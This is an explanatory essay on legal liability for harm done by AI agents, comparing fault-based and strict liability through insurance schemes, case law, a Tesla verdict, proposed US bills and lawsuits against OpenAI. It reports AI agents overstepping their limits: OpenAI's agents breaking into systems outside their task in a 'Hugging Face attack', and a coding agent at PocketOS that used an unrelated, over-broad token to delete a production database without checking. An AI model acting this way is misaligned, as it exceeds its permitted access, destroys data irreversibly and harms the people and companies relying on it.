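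Compulsory insurance would make some money available in advance. The US Price-Anderson Act has required it for nuclear power since 1957. As of 2024, the operator of a large reactor had to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, the operators of the country's roughly 95 large reactors would contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. In a sufficiently serious accident, operators can't defend themselves by arguing that they were not at fault.

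A pool like this gives companies a reason to care about one another's safety, because each pays for the others' accidents. It also gives insurers a reason to inspect their customers. But there are far fewer leading AI companies than reactors. If six companies copied the arrangement, each would have to promise about $2.6 billion to reach the same total. Insurers would also have little past experience to base prices on, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

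The nuclear scheme also caps what the industry pays. If the pool runs out, Congress decides what happens next, so the public bears some of the risk. The EU directive forbids such caps, but victims may still go unpaid if the company is bankrupt. A cap on damages with a guaranteed fund may give victims more than unlimited liability without one.

The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The amount would reflect the expected harm that the company could never have paid for:

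extra damages per accident = chance of catastrophe × harm the company could not pay for ÷ expected number of smaller accidents

Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its maker can pay only $100 billion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving $900 billion unpaid is an expected loss of $900 million. If the system is also expected to cause three smaller accidents that reveal the same danger, adding $300 million to the damages for each would make the maker pay for the whole risk. Weil would add the most to damages when the precautions against the smaller accident would also do the most to prevent the catastrophe.

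The Hugging Face attack is the kind of event Weil has in mind, since the agents did much less harm than their access allowed. However, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it thought the chance was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the extra damages would fall from $300 million per accident to $3 million. US courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that such damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Weil's proposal would require changes to ordinary tort law and might conflict with that constitutional limit. It also would not address a danger that causes no smaller accidents first.

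### Innovation, free software and misuse

The usual objection is that strict liability discourages useful inventions. Suppose human drivers cause $100 million of harm a year in a city and are at fault for $70 million of it, which their insurers pay. If a driverless fleet would cause $20 million of harm, its maker could pay for all of it and still pay less than the insurers do. But if the fleet would cause $80 million, its maker would pay $10 million more than the insurers, although the fleet is safer than the drivers it replaces. So strict liability may delay machines that are slightly safer than people, while hardly affecting those that are much safer. Requiring a defect, as the EU does, reduces this problem because the maker does not pay for every accident.

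Legal certainty could also encourage investment, which the European Union gives as a reason for the directive. The directive lets a manufacturer agree that a small software firm whose code it uses will not bear the cost of a defective component. The victim can still claim from the manufacturer.

A volunteer who publishes free code has no profits to pay damages with and no customers to share the cost. The directive therefore exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds the code into a product, the company is liable for its defects. This seems fair to volunteers, but it can leave no one liable when someone downloads a free AI model and runs it directly. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. The company can't update copies that other people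 have downloaded, so it may have little control over them. Someone who substantially modifies the model and supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer, but may be hard to find or unable to pay damages.

Makers also object to paying for what criminals do with their products. Under the directive, a maker's liability isn't reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw. But the product must still be defective, so the maker doesn't automatically pay when someone uses an agent to commit a crime. The victim would have to show that the public is entitled to expect better safeguards against that kind of misuse. Unlike the maker of a crowbar, a company that runs an agent on its own servers can monitor and stop it, which makes the victim's claim stronger.

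## The view that responsibility should follow fault

A single company controls almost everything about a driverless taxi, but several parties usually share control of an AI agent. A developer trains the model, a vendor may build it into a product, a deployer gives it passwords, and an employee tells it what to do. People who want responsibility to follow fault argue that each party should pay only for harm that it carelessly failed to prevent.

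Part of their case is about incentives. A deployer can often prevent a loss more easily than the developer, for example by not giving an agent data that its job doesn't require. If the developer always pays for the loss, deployers have little reason to take such precautions. Making each party pay for the losses its own carelessness causes gives all of them a reason to be careful.

Supporters of fault-based responsibility also think it is fairer. Strict liability makes people pay even when they took every reasonable precaution and did nothing wrong, as if they had agreed to insure the victim. Victims also learn from a finding of fault who did what. Sparrow thinks the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to that kind of explanation, and compensation alone doesn't provide it.

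Defenders of strict liability can accept much of this. The law could make the developer pay the victim first, then let the developer recover money from a careless deployer. The two sides would then disagree mostly about harm that happens when nobody was careless.

### What a victim has to prove

*Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion at the US Congress of how negligence applies to AI agents. The victim still has to prove a duty of care, a careless breach of it and a resulting injury that the law recognises. Duty and injury are usually easy to prove when a car hits somebody. They are harder to prove with agents, because many of their mistakes cause only financial loss, and courts often refuse to compensate strangers to the defendant for that.

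An American judge, Learned Hand, gave a well-known test of reasonable precautions in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 200 chance each year of deleting records worth $400,000, which is an expected loss of $2,000 a year. If a confirmation step would prevent this and costs $300 a year in staff time, leaving it out is careless, but it's reasonable not to pay someone $60,000 a year to watch the agent, because that costs far more than the expected loss.

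Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, but it helps explain why foreseeability is the difficult part. P has to be a probability that a reasonable person could have estimated beforehand. If an agent does something no agent has done before, its developer can argue that the risk appeared to be zero.

Whether that excuse works depends on how specifically the harm had to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case from 1963, workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of a child being burned was enough for liability, even though nobody could have predicted the explosion. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, an English court found an employer not liable. A cover had fallen into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later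 because of a reaction nobody knew about. A splash was foreseeable, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

An agent that breaks into another company could resemble either case. If the developer has already seen its agents get around restrictions, the break-in looks like another way of causing a known kind of harm. If nothing similar has happened before, the developer can argue that the break-in is more like the vat.

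That argument gets weaker with each incident. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview, says that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity. It also describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of free software, which independent researchers later linked to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it is investigating. After so much publicity, a developer would struggle to claim that an agent's break-in was unforeseeable, though the first victims of each new kind of failure may still go uncompensated.

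Causation can also be difficult to prove, because an agent may behave differently each time it attempts the same job. If r₀ is the accident rate without a safeguard and r₁ is the rate with it, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented a particular accident is:

(r₀ − r₁) ÷ r₀

Suppose a missing safeguard would have reduced accidents from ten per 10,000 jobs to six. The chance that it would have prevented any given accident is then 40%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so unless something else distinguishes their cases, all ten victims could lose, including the four whom the safeguard would have protected. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that safeguards probably wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack. In its later experiment, the instructions and software from its public products reduced attacks outside the task more than a hundredfold, which puts the chance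 that they would have prevented it above 99%.

### How a jury divided the fault for a Tesla crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

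Tesla's third of the fault came to $43 million, which implies total losses of about $130 million and a share of about $87 million for McGee. He had already settled with the victims separately. The jury thought he was twice as much at fault as Tesla, but Tesla has to pay far more because the punitive damages applied only to it.

The victims in *Benavides v. Tesla* claimed that the car was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn about its dangers, so they didn't have to prove carelessness in the usual way. The jury still divided responsibility by percentages, which shows that a court can combine a product-defect claim with a division of fault.

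Tesla has appealed, and on November 9 it was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports the appeal, saying the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims reply that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, Tesla caused some of his carelessness, which is a better account of a distracted driver than one that holds him solely responsible for his attention.

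The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's $43 million share, that limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

The case supports the view that juries can divide fault, but it was relatively simple because the jury had only two parties to compare, and one of them had taken his eyes off the road. Even so, the verdict came more than six years after the crash. If a case about an AI agent took as long, the developer would probably have replaced the model many times before the verdict.

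Dividing damages by percentage of fault can also leave victims without full compensation. In Florida, defendants generally pay only their own share. If a driver owes $87 million but has only $1 million, the victims lose the other $86 million, even if the carmaker could pay it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it found that a set of credentials didn't match, and it deleted a storage volume to solve the problem.

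To do that, it needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave full authority over the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the live data, and Railway kept the backups in the same place, so both were deleted.

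When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and had neither checked nor asked. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause, but this one is consistent with what happened.

| What contributed | Who controlled it | What would have prevented or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model guessed instead of asking | Anthropic | Training it to check before doing anything irreversible |
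| The agent could run a destructive command | Cursor | Blocking such commands without the user's approval |
| The token could do anything, and deletion needed no confirmation | Railway | Narrower tokens, a confirmation step and separate backups |
| The token was in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | Keeping it elsewhere, and keeping a recent backup of its own |

If any one of the first three parties had taken its precaution, PocketOS would probably have kept its data. Because each of them is a cause of the whole loss, a court can't divide the loss by how much each one caused. It would have to compare how careless they were.

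Railway's precautions look the easiest to take, since a confirmation step is a familiar feature and would also protect every customer from human mistakes. Railway later recovered the data and changed the command so that deletions take effect after a delay. PocketOS could easily have protected itself too, though Crane says it had no warning of how much the token could do. His account comes from the party that lost the data and had reason to blame its suppliers, but even by that account PocketOS shares some of the fault.

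Strict liability for the developer would have assigned the entire loss to Anthropic or Cursor. It would have given Railway no reason to add the confirmation step unless those companies could recover money from Railway. Accidents like this best support dividing responsibility by fault.

### "The AI did it"

Deployers are unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent. Dickinson Wright explains that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement discounts, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

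Dickinson Wright summarises the law as "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". This goes too far for accidents. A careful driver whose brakes fail without warning isn't negligent merely because they own the car. The same should apply to a deployer whose agent fails in a way no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

Laws against hacking are harder to apply because they generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000, but the unauthorized access must have been intentional. A company whose agent breaks into a server may not know about it until the victim calls. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm described this problem to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He praised ordinary tort law as flexible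 enough to apply to new situations but also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The next day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would replace the requirement of intent with a standard closer to carelessness. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop either of them.

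Under the "had reason to know" standard, a developer can't escape liability by not looking. OpenAI could hardly plead ignorance over the Hugging Face attack, since it was measuring its agents' hacking ability at the time. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, given that it had turned some of them off for the test and its staff had let the test continue after an alert.

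The rule for operators is less clear, because recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk, and it is doubtful that an agent can do that. Hawley's own description makes more sense. He said in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users would be liable for deploying agents "in a reckless way", so a court would have to examine the user's state of mind, not the agent's.

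Murphy said that the heads of large AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison. Under the existing Act, a first offence of recklessly causing damage through unauthorised access can bring up to five years in prison. Hawley said his proposal would increase criminal penalties. The threat of prison avoids one weakness of damages, that a company can treat them as a cost of doing business. But under a vague standard, an executive could go to prison for failing to predict what a jury would consider reasonable.

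The bill covers only hacking, so it probably wouldn't apply to the PocketOS deletion, where the agent used the company's own token on the company's own data.

### Other American proposals

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, covers more kinds of harm. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a critical article, quotes the bill's rule that developers are liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care". Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists other grounds for suing developers, including strict liability. To prove a defective design, a victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer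 was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill from March 2026 would make developers and deployers jointly liable for harm they both contributed to, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A victim could collect the full amount from either. That protects victims when one party is bankrupt, but a deployer with a small share of the fault could have to pay all of it.

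On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) says in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Current law serves these third parties worst, because they have no contract with the developer and had no say in how anyone used the agent.

None of these proposals is law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the form of AI legislation is still unclear and that the states may act sooner. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

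### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) says the suit accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings. The suit followed a review of conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University.

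On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. His motion cites the Hugging Face attack and, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), calls the company "grossly negligent". OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models.

A federal judge had returned the case to state court earlier that month (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state judge had not ruled on the attorney general's request when FOX 13 reported it in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. Dickinson Wright still described it as a request on November 9, and OpenAI had resumed training by then.

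Uthmeier is also one of the three attorneys general who want the Tesla verdict overturned. They argue in their brief that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably quote that brief, although he could consistently hold that OpenAI was careless and that the Tesla jury went too far.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law and its unfair competition law. It argues that the company can't avoid the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the case and points to its technical report on the attack, its slower development and the model it decided not to release. Those steps mostly came after the harm, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI was careful in July. LASST faces a difficulty too, because both laws generally limit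 private claims to people who have suffered a loss themselves.

### Contracts that move the loss

Even if a court divides responsibility by fault, a contract can change who ends up paying. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, so a stranger whom the agent harms can still sue the provider. But the customer may have promised to reimburse the provider for such claims. Suppose a court finds the provider 80% at fault for a $1 million loss and the customer 20%. If the customer made that promise, it pays the provider's $800,000 as well as its own $200,000.

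Contract terms that limit a developer's liability can be reasonable between companies that understand the risk, because the customer can ask for a lower price or buy insurance. They are less reasonable when the customer can't examine the model and every large provider offers similar terms. They also weaken the main argument for basing responsibility on fault, because a developer that can pass on the cost of its carelessness has less reason to be careful. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would both make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable.

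### When everyone was careful

Suppose a shop uses an agent to compare prices on suppliers' websites. The agent sends a series of ordinary-looking requests to a small museum that sells souvenirs. The requests trigger a fault nobody knew about and destroy the museum's ticketing records, which costs the museum $200,000. The developer had run every test a careful developer would run. The shop had given the agent only the access it needed, its employee had given sensible instructions, and the museum had maintained its system properly.

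| Rule | Who pays | What the developer has a reason to do | What the shop has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The museum | Take the precautions a court would expect | Take the precautions a court would expect |
| Strict liability for the developer | The developer | Take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents | Little, unless the developer can recover money from careless shops |
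| Strict liability for the deployer | The shop | Little, unless shops refuse to buy risky agents | Choose safer agents, limit their access and use them less |

Under the fault rule, the museum has a reason to buy insurance and keep extra backups. It has less reason to do so if someone else always pays for its losses, though a court can reduce the damages awarded to a careless victim. The EU's new directive wouldn't help the museum, because only human beings can claim under it.

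Strict liability and a fault rule can create similar incentives. Suppose the developer has a million agents in use, and they cause ten accidents like this each year, for a total of $2 million. A research team costing $600,000 a year could find and remove half of the faults, saving $1 million. Under strict liability, the developer would hire the team because it would save $400,000 overall. Under Hand's test, failing to hire the team would be careless, because its $600,000 cost is less than the $1 million in harm it would prevent. So either rule would give the developer a reason to hire the team, provided the court knew these figures.

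A real court probably wouldn't know them. The museum would have to identify a precaution that no developer had tried and prove that it would have worked. The claim would also fail on causation, because if a team prevents half of the accidents, it isn't more likely than not that it would have prevented this one. Under strict liability, nobody has to prove what the team would have achieved, because the developer can work that out privately and keep the savings.

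A fault rule works better than strict liability when the best precaution is one that someone other than the strictly liable party would have to take. If shops could prevent most of these accidents by restricting agents to a list of approved websites, making the developer pay would give shops little reason to do so. The developer could make the list a default setting, but it wouldn't know which websites each shop needs.

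Proving fault is also expensive. If lawyers and experts would cost the museum $150,000, it may not sue over a $200,000 loss even when somebody was careless. The rule gives companies that expect few claims less reason to be careful than it appears to.

### Who can best prevent the failure?

The choice between the rules depends partly on whether the same party is usually best placed to prevent accidents. If developers nearly always are, making them pay is simple and gives them a reason to prevent accidents. If the best-placed party varies from one accident to the next, a fixed rule will often make the wrong party pay.

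The two best-documented incidents suggest that the best liability rule may depend on the setting. At PocketOS, both the hosting provider and the customer could have taken easy precautions. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set their tasks, so hardly anyone else could share the fault. The case for strict liability is strong when a developer is training or testing its own agents, because no customer's carelessness could contribute to the harm. Once customers choose the tasks and permissions, there is a better case for basing liability on fault.

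Two incidents aren't enough to settle this. Investigators would need to examine a few hundred, including minor ones, and record the precautions each party could have taken and their cost. Where possible, they should rerun each incident with one precaution added at a time.

### Can courts judge reasonable care?

A fault rule also needs courts that can tell careful developers from careless ones. Courts have made similar judgments before without waiting for an industry to agree on standards. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if they had received the weather forecast by radio. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that the owners should have provided them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

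A judge can assess a radio much more easily than a monitoring system for thousands of agents. The judge can understand what the captain would have learned from a forecast, but would need experts to say whether a monitor should have caught a particular sequence of actions. The best experts often work for the defendant or its competitors.

Congress could have an agency write the standards. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology produce guidelines for tracking and monitoring agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Guidelines would make verdicts easier to predict, but they become outdated as agents improve. A company that followed them might also escape liability for a danger it knew the guidelines didn't cover.

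A draft bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would instead require certain agents to act with the care and skill of "an ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position. This standard would be easy to apply to PocketOS. A prudent contractor who wasn't sure what a command would delete would have asked, and a jury can see that without knowing how a language model works. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out another advantage. Employers are liable for their employees' legal wrongs, and giving agents legal duties would allow courts to extend that rule to agents.

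However, judging the agent's conduct is very different from judging the conduct of its developer and deployer. Even if they took every reasonable precaution, they could still have to pay because the agent acted imprudently, which for them is close to strict liability. The comparison with human conduct also fails when the agents' behavior has no human equivalent, such as 1,200 agents sharing discoveries on an improvised message board.

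Researchers could test whether courts can judge fault consistently before many cases reach them. They could give the same incident files, with the outcomes removed, to separate panels of judges and engineers, and ask whether each party had taken reasonable care. If the panels mostly agreed, developers could learn what the law expects, and a fault rule could work without detailed standards. If they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, a company could not reliably avoid liability by being careful, and a fault rule would lose much of its appeal.
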